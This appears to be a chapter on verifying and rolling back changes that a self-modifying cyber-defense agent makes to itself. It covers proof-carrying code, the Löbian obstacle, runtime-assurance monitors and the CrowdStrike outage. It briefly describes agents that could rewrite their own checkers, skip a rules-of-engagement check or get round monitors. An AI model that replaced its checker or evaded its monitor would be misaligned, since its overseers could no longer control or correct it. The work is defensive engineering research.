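*SWE-ABS* and the other patch studies concern ordinary software, whereas *Small but Mighty* (2026) measures how well tests screen changes to an agent's scaffold. In this experiment, GPT-5.4 revised eight modules of a small coding agent. Some revisions were supposed to preserve a module's behavior, and others contained a related mistake that altered it. For example, storing a function's result to save time is harmless unless the function reads data that changes. After two people verified the revisions, 470 remained.

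The tool TeSearch generated a compact test suite from each unmodified module. These suites rejected 59.9 percent of the revisions that altered behavior, while the project's existing tests rejected 25.3 percent. The generated suites also wrongly rejected 10 of the 253 harmless revisions, and the existing tests rejected none. Each decision took 3.5 seconds and required no calls to a language model, which makes the method attractive for a small onboard computer.

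But two-fifths of the altered versions still passed. The suites also define the old behavior as correct, so they could reject a better detector along with a broken one. They are suited to revisions meant only to make the agent faster or smaller. For example, a suite with at least one test involving a protected program would catch a version that saves half a second by dropping the rules-of-engagement check.

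### Attacking the patch

Security patches need a harder test, because the attacker can change the attack after the patch appears. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a fault in the compiler of mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, that caused a memory error when the program ran. An agent's patch protected only one of the several routines where the error could surface, and did not fix the fault in the compiler. The patch still passed, because it was tested only on one input known to cause the crash. *PatchBench* therefore also tests patches on related inputs, and on harmless ones to check that the program still works.

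Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, go further and have one agent attack each patch that another agent writes:

1. The attacking agent builds a working exploit for the reported flaw.
2. The patching agent changes the program until the exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different exploit of the same flaw that works against the patched program.
4. If a test run confirms the new exploit, the patching agent has to block it as well as the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats within a fixed limit.

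In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a new exploit in 41 percent of runs after the patch had blocked the first one. The final patches were tested against separate exploits that neither agent had seen. They blocked 84.7 percent of the exploits that the official fixes stop, while a single attempt by the coding agent Claude Code blocked 78.1 percent. For exploits that the official fixes miss, the final patches blocked 62.5 percent and Claude Code's blocked 42.1 percent.

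Official fixes miss some exploits because people also patch only the attack they know about. In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives, tried to stop archives from writing files outside the chosen folder. Their fix checked that the file's path began with the folder's path. If the folder was /tmp/x/target, a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL passed because its path began with the same characters. The developers did not correct the comparison for more than nine years.

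Iranmanesh and colleagues acknowledge that the attacking agent's search is limited, so its failure to find an exploit does not prove that a change is safe. The method would also be risky on an infected vehicle, because malware that took control of the attacking agent could use it to find new exploits.

### Languages that rule out some failures

Tests cover only some of a program's possible runs, but a checker can cover all of them by restricting what programs may contain. Linux does this with eBPF, a facility that runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, often to filter or monitor network traffic. A fault there could crash the whole computer, so the kernel checks each program with a verifier before loading it.

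The verifier traces the paths through the program without running it. Along each path, it tracks what kind of value each register (a small storage slot in the processor) holds and the range that value can take. Suppose a program reads byte i of a 64-byte message, counting from zero. The verifier accepts this only if it can prove that i is at most 63, for instance because the program has just checked. It also rejects programs that use a value they never set, programs with loops it can't prove will end, and programs it hasn't finished checking after examining a million instructions.

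This is a conservative checker, which Rice's theorem permits, and it rejects safe programs that it can't verify. Programmers have to give each loop a fixed maximum number of iterations, split long programs into pieces, and sometimes add a redundant check just to pass verification. The agent on the parked vehicle could write its slow-scan detector within these limits by counting connection attempts in a table of fixed size. Neither a language model nor a planner that searches until it finds a response would fit within them.

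The verifier's approval means that a program should not crash or hang the kernel, but the program may still do its job badly. For example, a rule that exempts tire reports from inspection would pass. The verifier is also complex software, and researchers have found flaws in it that let a malicious program take control of the kernel.

### Changes that arrive with a proof

George Necula proposed a more flexible arrangement in 1997, called proof-carrying code. Whoever produces a program also supplies a formal proof that it is safe, and the host only has to check the proof:

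1. The host's owner writes a safety policy, a precise statement of what any new code must respect.
2. The producer writes the code and a proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The host derives from the code a logical statement that, if true, guarantees obedience to the policy.
4. A small checker goes through the proof step by step and confirms that it proves this statement.

Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one is very hard. The host doesn't need to trust the producer. If malware alters the code on the way, the statement derived from it changes, and the old proof normally fails the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy. A language model could therefore write both the code and the proof, because the checker would reject an invalid proof.

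For the vehicle, the policy might require that every path to a quarantine command first call the rules-of-engagement check. The agent could then not install the faster version that skips the check, however well that version scored on recorded attacks. A version that passed the check the wrong program's name would still satisfy this policy, so the policy also has to cover what the code passes to the check. Some goals cannot be written as such a policy. For example, nobody has a complete formal definition of malware, so there is nothing to prove a detector of new malware against.

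Proof-carrying code can accept programs that eBPF has to reject, but only if the producer finds a proof. The host also has to rely on the policy, the step that derives the statement to be proved, the checker and the processor, because a mistake in any of these can make a valid proof worthless.

### Proofs about code that rewrites itself

Proofs about programs usually state what must hold before each block of code runs and what will hold afterwards. They also assume that the code does not change. If one block overwrites another while the program runs, the proof still describes the old instructions.

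Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg removed this assumption in their 2007 paper *Certified Self-Modifying Code*. Their logic treats code as ordinary data in memory, so the statement attached to a block of code can also specify which instructions the memory must hold. A block that rewrites another must leave memory in the state the next block requires. They can reason about one region of memory at a time, so they don't have to redo every proof after each rewrite. They checked the logic's soundness with Coq, a program that verifies proofs, and used the logic to certify working examples such as a boot loader and programs that generate code as they run.

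This shows that self-modifying programs can be certified. But the people who certified these programs could describe in advance exactly what code the programs would write. No such description exists for a patch that a language model writes during a mission. The logic would be more useful for verifying the agent's installer, a small program whose job is known. Engineers could prove before the mission that the installer only runs code the checker has accepted, and require each new patch to come with its own proof.

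### A machine that may replace its own checker

The installer and checker stay fixed in this arrangement, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has no such fixed part. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes it, the machine starts with a two-part program. One part acts in the world, and the other searches for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it will yield a higher value of the machine's utility function. When it finds both, the machine switches. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that the replacement can include a new proof searcher, so the machine can rewrite the procedure it uses to approve changes.

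The proof has to show that switching now is better than keeping the current program and continuing to search. Schmidhuber argued that the machine therefore avoids changes that help immediately but prevent something better later. The machine will also miss any useful change if it can't prove that the change is useful.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objects that such proofs are only as reliable as their assumptions. The machine must start with probabilities for what it might observe and for how reliable its memory is. These probabilities are arbitrary, so its proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates. An agent that assumes malware can't alter its log could correctly prove that a change is useful, but the change could fail once the malware alters the log.

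### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

Even with sound assumptions, a machine that approves successors by proof runs into a logical difficulty. Suppose an agent acts only after proving in a formal system Σ that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. The agent can't foresee every action the successor will take, so it seeks a general guarantee that any action Σ proves safe is in fact safe.

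Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any system at least as powerful as standard arithmetic:

if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system Σ and wants a general guarantee that whatever Σ proves is true. Let X be the claim that deleting the braking software is safe. The guarantee includes the case "if Σ proves X, then X is true". If the agent could prove this case in Σ, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove X, with no evidence about the brakes. It could prove that any other action is safe in the same way, even if the action is unsafe, so an agent whose system is sound can't prove the guarantee.

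It can sometimes prove such a guarantee for a weaker system. But then each successor must reason in a weaker system than its predecessor, and after enough changes little reasoning power remains. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

Some replies change the logic. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) develops a system with a separate notion of what an agent is entitled to assert, which replaces provability in some of its roles. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to three common assumptions about knowledge and belief: that an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes whatever its logic proves. In logics widely used in game theory and computer science, these assumptions lead to contradictions when an agent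 can reason about itself. The paper offers two logics that avoid the obstacle. Both works are theoretical, and neither provides a checker that an agent could use.

An agent can also give up proof and instead estimate whether a successor will do better. It then doesn't need the general guarantee, but its estimate may be wrong.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* also mentions restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, which is the most practical answer for a defense agent. If the checker never changes, the agent doesn't have to trust its successor's future judgments, because the same checker will examine every later change. The obstacle then doesn't arise when the agent installs a new detector or log reader. But the agent can't repair a flaw in the checker and has to wait for people to do it.

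### Verification systems built in 2026

Researchers have begun to build such restrictions into self-evolving agents. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The agents rewrite their own workflow and the logic that adapts it, but the proof checker, the scoring and the management of test problems are in a fixed runtime they cannot change. This design suits mathematics well because a program can reliably check the agent's output, a proof. No program can check as reliably whether a defense agent's action, such as a quarantine, was right.

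*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies proof to agents that contain language models. Nobody can prove what a language model will write, so each call to the model has a contract, a formal condition that the output must meet. The surrounding code samples an answer, checks it against the contract, tries again if necessary, and finally uses a fallback known to comply. A verifier proves that the whole program meets its specification for every valid input, whatever the model's parameters, so the proof remains valid after further training. The training that eroded the model's refusals in the Absolute-Zero experiments could not have broken such a contract.

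In tests on four kinds of task, SEVerA never violated a specification and outperformed the systems it was compared with. On a benchmark in which agents add the annotations needed to verify a program, it succeeded on 97.0 percent of problems, while the best alternative succeeded on 86.9 percent. On airline customer service, it completed 52.6 percent of tasks with a small eight-billion-parameter model, more than an earlier constrained agent completed with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

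The guarantee depends on checker programs that the user supplies and the system trusts. For airline refunds, a checker can compare each action with a written policy. On the vehicle, it could confirm that a response doesn't target protected software, but not that the response will remove the malware. An agent could also satisfy its contracts by using the fallback every time. Banerjee and colleagues found that many programs met their specification but were nearly useless for the task.

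### Statistical limits and paired comparisons

When proof is not possible, an agent can still limit the total risk from repeated testing. Pu and colleagues describe two rules for this. PACE bounds the chance of wrongly accepting a candidate that the agent tests adaptively, and SGM divides an allowance for error among successive updates.

A simple error budget, separate from either rule, shows how many more tests this requires. Suppose the agent tolerates a 5 percent chance of ever accepting a change that fails more than once in 10,000 uses. It spends half of this budget on the first candidate, a quarter on the second, and so on. The tenth candidate gets 0.05/2^10, or about 0.005 percent, and needs about 99,000 clean tests, compared with 30,000 if a single candidate used the full 5 percent. Each further candidate needs about 7,000 more tests than the one before. The budget limits the harm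 from trying many candidates, but only if no adversary chooses the situations.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, a system built around a fixed error budget. Its language model stays frozen, and the agent can change only a small component that steers the model and the scaffold around it. Each change needs a statistical certificate that remains valid even if the agent checks the results repeatedly and stops at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary test. On 52 SWE-bench Verified problems, SEA's full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Chance may explain part of these small gains. Sengupta found that the choice of model mattered more, since the certificates can only select among things the frozen model can already do.

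*DoppelVet* (2026) addresses ties, where two versions look the same to the verifier but differ in safety. Before the agent saves an update, the system constructs an alternative that the verifier can't distinguish from the update, runs both from the same starting state and compares what happens. Over ten generations of self-updates, this reduced the share of runs that suffered any degradation from 30.39 to 0.43 percent, and no degradation remained at the end. The verifier needed no retraining. However, the comparison can only reveal differences that appear while the two versions are running.

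The experiments with SEVerA, SEA and *DoppelVet* used benchmarks, where nothing tried to interfere with the checker. On a shared host, malware with enough access could replace the checker or forge its verdict, and examining the change more closely would not reveal the tampering.

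## Installing a change in a running system and undoing it

A new version can pass every check and still fail when the agent installs it. Most checks start the new version from scratch, but a running agent has open connections, half-finished responses and data in the old version's format. The agent could stop the old version and start the new one, but it would lose its record of what is happening on the host and leave the host unguarded during the restart. Dynamic software updating avoids both problems by replacing a program while it runs and keeping its data.

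*A Testing Based Empirical Study of Dynamic Software Update Safety Restrictions* (Hayden, Hardisty and colleagues, 2009) gives a small example of how updating a running program can go wrong. In the old version of the program, one function passes a number to a second function, which adds five and returns the result. In the new version, the first function passes the number's memory address, and the second changes the number stored there. Each version works on its own. But in many updating systems, a function that is running when the update arrives finishes in its old form, while every later call goes to the new code. If the update arrives just after the first function has started, the old code passes the number zero, the new code treats zero as a memory address, and the program crashes.

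### A rule table that gains a field

Stored data can cause the same kind of failure. Suppose the agent on the parked vehicle filters traffic on the internal network. Each rule has three fields: a source, a service and an action (allow or block). When a connection opens, the agent copies the matching rule into a table of open connections so it can handle later messages without searching the rules again. The agent then installs a new version of its code that catches slow port scans. Each rule in this version has a fourth field, the number of ports the source may try per hour.

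Three connections are open at the time, to the navigation computer, the tire sensors and a maintenance laptop. Each field takes four bytes, so the old records are 12 bytes long and begin at bytes 0, 12 and 24. The new code reads records of 16 bytes, beginning at bytes 0, 16 and 32. If the agent swaps the code and leaves the table alone, the new code misreads all three records:

- For the navigation computer, it reads the first three fields correctly. It then takes the tire sensors' source address as the port limit.
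- For the tire sensors, it starts four bytes late. It takes the service as the source, the action as the service, and the laptop's source address as the action.
- For the laptop, it takes the action as the source and then reads past the end of the table. It may pick up unrelated data, or it may crash.

A correct update therefore includes a state transfer, which converts the data as well as replacing the code:

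1. The agent finishes the message it is handling and holds new ones in a queue.
2. It creates a second table with room for three 16-byte records.
3. It copies the three old fields of each record and fills in the fourth.
4. It switches to the new code and the new table together.
5. It processes the queued messages, and keeps the old table in case it has to go back.

*Mutatis Mutandis* (2007), a formal study of live updating, explains that the fourth step has to be a single switch because different parts of a program must never rely on different formats of the same data at the same time.

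The third step involves copying and also deciding what port limit, if any, to apply to connections opened before the update. The old version never counted how many ports each source had tried, so the conversion can't recover that number. A limit of 10 ports could cut off a technician whose laptop legitimately checks 40. With no limit, malware that connected before the update could keep scanning for as long as it kept the connection open.

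### Waiting for a safe moment

The agent also has to choose when to make the switch. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The Evolving Philosophers Problem*, defined a safe state for replacing one component of a system whose components exchange messages. They call a component quiescent when four conditions hold:

- it is not in the middle of an exchange that it started;
- it will not start a new one;
- it is not serving an exchange that another component started;
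- no other component has started, or will start, an exchange that needs its response.

The last condition requires the other components to cooperate, but malware on the host could keep an exchange open and delay the update indefinitely. A defense agent therefore needs a time limit, after which it breaks off the exchange or abandons the update.

Many updating systems use a simpler test based only on the program itself. Activeness safety blocks an update while any function it changes is running or waiting for another function to return. A looser test, con-freeness safety, allows such an update if the old code still to run won't call a function or use data whose type the update changes.

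Hayden and colleagues measured both tests on three years of updates to two server programs, OpenSSH and vsftpd. In a set of test runs, they applied each update at every point where the timing could affect the result, which gave 9.8 million trials. With no restriction on timing, 1.48 million trials failed. Activeness safety reduced the failures to about 495 but blocked 38 percent of the updates that would have succeeded. Con-freeness safety blocked only 24 percent of those but let through about 48,000 failures.

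Even the stricter test, activeness safety, allows some updates that cause failures. Suppose an update moves the step that reserves a block of memory from one function to another that runs earlier. If the update is installed after the earlier function finishes but before the later one starts, the program runs the old version of the first and the new version of the second, and neither reserves the memory. Activeness safety allows the update because neither function is active at that moment, and the program crashes.

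Hayden and colleagues saw no failures when they allowed updates only at a few points they had chosen by hand in the servers' main loops. Such a safe update point might fall between one request and the next. Engineers could mark similar points in a defense agent before the mission. But if the agent later rewrote its main loop, it would have to find new points itself, and the experiment gives no evidence that a program can do this reliably.

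Whether it is safe to swap versions can also depend on what other programs have already received. *An Event-based Formal Framework for Dynamic Software Update* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2015) describes a service that issues access tokens and later verifies them. The new version uses stronger encryption and can't verify tokens from the old one. If the swap happens after a client has received a token but before the server has checked it, the whole system gets stuck. The service stores nothing that would reveal the problem, because the client holds the token. The paper therefore proposes a monitor that tracks the exchanges between programs and permits the swap only when no old token is waiting to be verified.

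### Why no test can approve every update

In 1996, Gupta, Jalote and Barua proposed that an update is valid if the running program, after the switch, eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by running from the start. They also proved that no procedure can decide in every case whether an update is valid.

No procedure can decide, for every live update, whether the system will reach a normal state of the new version. Suppose the old version always leaves a flag at 0, and the new version sets it to 1 whenever it starts from scratch. If the new code finds a 0, it runs an arbitrary program P, then sets the flag to 1 and continues normally. After a live update, the system therefore reaches a normal state of the new version only if P finishes. A procedure that could judge every update could then determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible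 in 1936. As with Rice's theorem, a conservative test is still possible, but it rejects some valid updates.

The criterion itself also has weaknesses. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a version of vsftpd that introduced a limit on the number of connections from one computer. Suppose a computer has more connections than the new limit when the update arrives. If the server preserves them and they stay open indefinitely, it never reaches a state that the new version allows, so the update is invalid. If the server drops every connection, the update is valid but has little advantage over restarting the server.

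One proposal is for programmers to specify what must remain true for the program's users. For a database, they might specify that a value stored before the update is still there afterwards. The method combines the old version, the new version and the conversion code into one program that simulates the update at every permitted point. Existing verification tools can then check the combined program. In tests on several updates, including six releases of the Redis database, these tools found both planted and accidental errors in the conversion code. Checking the combined program took about four times as long as checking a single version.

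For the vehicle, engineers could specify before the mission, for example, that the navigation computer's connection must survive every update, and a checker in the fixed core could test each change against that requirement. The vsftpd case shows that somebody also has to decide which connections the agent may drop, because malware may be using one of them.

### Patching within microseconds

Some programs can't pause while a table is converted. A motor controller that corrects its output 1,000 times a second has 1,000 microseconds for each cycle. Hot patching fixes such a device without restarting it, usually by redirecting the processor from the faulty code to a small replacement. *HERA*, a system tested on two medical devices, writes the replacement in the background, then switches to it with a single instruction that nothing can interrupt. The switch takes a short, constant time, so engineers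 can plan for it.

*RapidPatch* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2022) runs its patches as eBPF programs, the restricted kind that Linux verifies before loading. Each patch added less than 8 microseconds of delay on average, or 0.8 percent of a motor controller's cycle. The system runs on devices with as little as 64 kilobytes of memory and a 64 MHz processor. *AutoPatch* (2024) generates its patches automatically and reports an average total delay of less than 12.7 microseconds. It also reports performing about 50 percent better than *RapidPatch* in its own comparison, so the two figures evidently measure different things. *Kintsugi* (Mackensen, Niesler and colleagues, 2025) extended hot patching to devices that copy their software into working memory and run it from there.

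These figures cover small security fixes and exclude the time needed to write and check a patch or convert a large table. If converting one record took a microsecond, a table of 50,000 would stop the motor controller for 50 cycles. Ginseng, the updating system in the OpenSSH and vsftpd experiments, avoids one long pause by converting each value when the program next uses it, but the program must then check the format at every access. In *Practical Dynamic Software Updating*, Neamtiu (2008) used Ginseng to update real programs through series of releases spanning ten months to four years, and found the slowdown noticeable but modest. Even so, An and colleagues wrote in 2015 that live updating remained rare, mainly because an update can cause faults that neither version has on its own.

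### Protections that stop code from changing

A host's own defenses may block the update. Many operating systems don't allow a region of memory to be writable and executable at the same time. This stops malware from running instructions it has injected as data, but it also stops an agent from running a function it has just written. Code signing makes the host refuse any program without a valid signature from an approved key. Secure boot applies the same rule at startup, when each stage checks the next before running it. An agent that altered its stored code might work normally until the vehicle's next restart and then fail to start. Anti-malware tools look for programs that write and launch other programs, as a self-updating agent does.

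Switching these protections off for the agent would give malware the same opening. Engineers can instead design the agent so that it can change itself while the protections stay on.

An agent that uses interpreted rules keeps its machine code fixed and reads the rules as data. Adding a rule doesn't change executable memory or invalidate the program's signature. But a rule can do only what the interpreter supports, so it can't repair a flaw in the log reader. Protections that examine only code also won't detect a harmful rule.

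A signed loader accepts new machine code that carries a valid signature, so the agent can replace its log reader this way. While the host is disconnected, something on the host has to sign the code, so malware that gained use of the signing key could approve its own programs.

A separate updater is a small program in the fixed core, and the only one allowed to change the agent's code. The agent submits proposed code. Once the checker accepts it, the updater writes it into non-executable memory, then makes that memory executable and no longer writable. Malware that takes over the agent still can't write code directly. However, the updater becomes a valuable target, and any flaw in it remains until people repair it.

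An updater can also guard the signing key and sign only what the checker has accepted, which suits the occasional code repair. Interpreted rules are enough for most changes a defense agent is likely to need, such as new thresholds, detection rules and plans. A bad rule can still bring down the host, even though the program itself never changes.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly inside the Windows kernel and receives new detection rules as files that a built-in interpreter reads. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as "configuration data" and "not code or a kernel driver". The company has each new release of the Windows program certified through a Microsoft testing scheme, but it can send out new rules without changing the program. On July 19, 2024, it sent out two rules, written and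 released by people rather than an autonomous agent, and computers that received them crashed.

The definition for one type of rule listed 21 fields, while the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first, because the early rules of this type had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the interpreter looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20, read past the end and crashed Windows. The new code in the vehicle example made the same mistake when it read the laptop's old record, but here the program was old and the data was new.

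Several checks missed the mismatch. The program that validated new rules was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. A stress test also passed, and several earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines. The 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the last field, so adding more like them would not have helped. An agent that builds its tests from rules that already work could overlook a fault in the same way.

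Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the faulty file. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to do this by hand on every computer unless their administrators could automate it. An unmanned vehicle out of contact would have nobody to do this. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery (Microsoft, 2024), and CrowdStrike had about 99 percent of its Windows installations back online by July 29.

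CrowdStrike has since made the interpreter check that a value exists before reading it. On the vehicle, such a check belongs in the fixed core, so that a bad rule would cause an error message instead of a crash. The company also now releases new rules in stages, starting with a small group of machines. A lone vehicle can't do that, but it could first try a rule on the computer it can best spare.

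Refusing all new rules works only temporarily. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* notes that Falcon keeps working if customers pause its updates but becomes less effective over time.

### Returning to the last good version

An isolated host has to recover without help, so it needs a second complete copy of its software, called an image. Embedded devices commonly combine two images with a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that restarts the computer unless the software resets it regularly. An update might proceed as follows:

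1. The updater writes the new version into the spare image, B, while the agent keeps running from image A.
2. It marks B as being on trial and restarts the computer from it.
3. The software resets the watchdog every ten seconds. If B crashes or hangs, the resets stop and the watchdog restarts the computer.
4. The boot loader, the small program that chooses an image at startup, counts the trial starts. After three without a confirmation, it returns to A.
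5. If B passes its health checks for a set period, the updater marks it as good and keeps A in reserve.

The boot loader and its counter have to be in the fixed core, because otherwise a faulty version could edit the counter and extend its own trial forever. A simpler controller also has to keep a moving vehicle under control during each restart.

The rollback image has to include the agent's rules as well as its program. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that a faulty file put computers into reboot loops. Restarting them was not enough because the file, which held rules for CrowdStrike's Falcon agent, was still there. An older copy of Falcon with the same interpreter flaw would also have crashed on reading it. Recovery required removing the faulty rules, which a boot loader could do by restoring the previous ones after several failed starts.

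A watchdog detects only crashes and hangs. It would miss the fault in the agent that exempted tire reports from inspection, because that agent would keep resetting the watchdog's timer. The health checks therefore have to test the agent's behavior, for example by replaying a known attack, and have to run outside the code that has just changed. Some faults take time to appear, as with the refund-granting agent in the simulation by Shao and colleagues, so the updater should keep the old version until well after the trial ends.

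Keeping two images need not double the storage. If only the scaffold changes, both images can share one copy of the language model.

The old program also needs data it can read. Once the connection table uses 16-byte records, the old version, which expects 12-byte records, would misread it, just as the new version misread the old table. *Mutatis Mutandis* mentions functions that convert new values back to the old format. This is easy for the port limit, which the old version can drop. Restoring the saved table instead would lose every connection opened after the update. An attacker may also try to force a return to an old version with a known flaw, so the agent can't treat every return as safe.

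### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores the agent's software but not everything the software has affected. An and colleagues compare a live update to replacing a player in the middle of a game. The new player need not know what the old one was thinking, but has to play from the position the old one left. Likewise, when a rollback brings back the old version, it has to work from the situation the newer version left.

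Suppose the new version wrongly concludes that the maintenance computer is infected. It deletes a program on that computer, warns the agents on other vehicles and stops a motor. After a rollback, the old version can restore the deleted program only if a backup exists. It can send a correction, but by then the link may be down and the other agents may have already cut off the maintenance computer. It can restart the motor but can't move the vehicle back to where it was or undo a collision. *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (2025) cites Stuxnet, malware that altered the programs of industrial controllers to change the speed of centrifuges. Restoring those programs would not have repaired a damaged centrifuge.

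While a new version is on trial, an agent can reduce the harm by postponing actions it can't reverse. It could quarantine a file instead of deleting it, hold warnings for a few minutes, and let the old version keep controlling the motors. This works poorly in an emergency, because the delay also gives the malware more time to act. An agent that installs a new response during an attack may have to use it immediately, including any part it can't undo.

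## Limiting the damage a changed agent can do

Tests and proofs of new code can miss a flaw that leads to an irreversible action, which has to be stopped before it takes effect. Runtime assurance uses a simpler, verified supervisor to monitor what the agent's unverified code does and take over before that code can cause serious harm. The supervisor doesn't depend on how the code is written, so it keeps working however often the agent rewrites its code, as long as the agent can't rewrite the supervisor.

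### A backup that can always recover

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known form of runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. An unverified controller normally runs the machine. A verified backup controller usually performs worse but keeps the machine safe. A verified monitor hands control to the backup before the machine can reach a state from which the backup couldn't save it.

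*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these states. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable states, R, are the admissible states from which the backup can keep the machine in R forever. A car moving at 20 meters per second toward a wall one meter away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time.

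Let x be the current state, u the action that the unverified controller proposes, and Reach(x, u) the set of states the machine could enter before the monitor's next check. The monitor allows the action only if

Reach(x, u) ⊆ R

which means that every state the machine could enter is recoverable.

Suppose a vehicle is moving at speed v, a distance d from an obstacle. Its backup controller brakes at 5 meters per second squared, so it needs v²/10 meters to stop, and the recoverable states are those with d ≥ v²/10. The monitor checks every half second, and the agent can accelerate at up to 2 meters per second squared. From 20 meters per second, the vehicle could reach 21 and cover 10.25 meters before the next check. Stopping from 21 takes another 44.1 meters. To be safe whatever the agent does, the monitor leaves the agent in control only if the obstacle is at least 54.35 meters away.

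Suppose the obstacle is 60 meters away and the agent, after a bad change, accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check, the vehicle is 49.75 meters from the obstacle. After another half second of acceleration, it would be 39 meters away and moving at 22 meters per second, and it would need 48.4 meters to stop. The monitor therefore switches to the backup, and the vehicle stops 5.65 meters short of the obstacle. If the monitor had checked only whether the vehicle could stop if it braked immediately, it would have left the agent in control for another half second, and the vehicle would have hit the obstacle at nearly 10 meters per second.

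The calculation depends on the brakes and the distance reading, but not on the agent's code. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 4 meters per second squared, stopping from 21 meters per second takes about 55 meters, and the vehicle hits the obstacle even though the monitor worked as designed. Malware that adds 10 meters to the distance reading also causes a collision.

### Finding the recoverable states

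Most machines have more than two variables, so finding R is harder. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a method that approximates R in advance by an ellipsoid, the set of states x for which xᵀPx < 1. Engineers calculate the matrix P for the backup controller. The monitor then does only a few multiplications per check. Other systems calculate the reachable states while the machine is moving. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the monitor switches to the backup controller if the vehicle's reachable states overlap an obstacle or the reachable states of another vehicle.

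Engineers disagree about how much to verify beforehand. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some concentrate on verifying the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, while others assume nothing about the backup, so the monitor has to check the backup's plans as they arrive. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes systems that check each proposed sequence of commands at run time and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

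Checking plans as they arrive suits an agent that changes itself, because the agent could improve its emergency plans too. On the vehicle, the agent might submit a new braking plan with every maneuver. If the monitor couldn't confirm the new plan in time, it would carry out the last braking plan that had passed the check. As with proof-carrying code, the monitor wouldn't have to trust whoever wrote the plan.

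The same 2026 paper describes Simplex as a good fit for machines with little computing power. Of the alternatives it reviews, filters that correct individual commands can make the controls chatter, methods that blend two controllers' outputs are hard to certify, and calculating reachable states takes a lot of processing. It also concludes that the switching can only be as good as engineers' description of the states from which the backup can recover. SEVerA's contracts and fallbacks are a similar arrangement for agents built on language models, and both approaches require people to define what counts as safe.

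### Why a computer is harder to supervise than a vehicle

Engineers can predict braking from physical laws and measurements, but they have no comparable model of how stopping a program affects the rest of a vehicle's software. If an agent quarantines the program that keeps the clocks synchronized, the brake controller may start rejecting messages a few seconds later because their timestamps look too old. To predict this, the monitor would need an accurate model of how the programs depend on one another, and every update can change those dependencies. A monitor designed for the worst case will block almost every useful response.

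There may be no safe state to fall back to. A car can stop, but no state of a working computer is safe against all malware. Disconnecting a vehicle's internal network stops malware from spreading but may also cut off the steering. Returning to a fixed set of rules leaves the host with a defender that the malware may already be able to evade. Kott suggests that in exceptional cases an agent might contact a human controller, enter a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself. But a disconnected agent cannot reach a controller, and one that destroys itself leaves the malware unopposed.

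The monitor may also be running on a compromised computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup and the monitor run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one breaks the guarantee. Malware could be written to cause such a fault. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) cites work from 2018 on supervising a controller that may be under an undetectable cyberattack. The method plans and runs trusted controllers to keep the machine out of danger. This protects the machine's motion but does not prevent malware from copying its files.

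A more modest approach is to supervise only the effects that people can define. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) gives each component a contract that states what it may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. On the vehicle, the internal network might guarantee that brake messages arrive within 20 milliseconds as long as it has power. If delays reached 15 milliseconds after the agent blocked some traffic, the monitor could lift the block without knowing why the agent imposed it. This would help keep the brakes working, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the maps.

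### What belongs in the fixed core

*Certified Control* (2021) sets two conditions for relying on a monitor: its check must be sufficient to ensure safety, and it must be suitably isolated. The fixed core therefore has to contain the monitor, the backup controller and the switch that lets them override the agent. The monitor and backup controller also need at least one source of readings that the agent can't alter, because even a monitor with perfect code can let a vehicle crash if the agent gives it a false distance to an obstacle.

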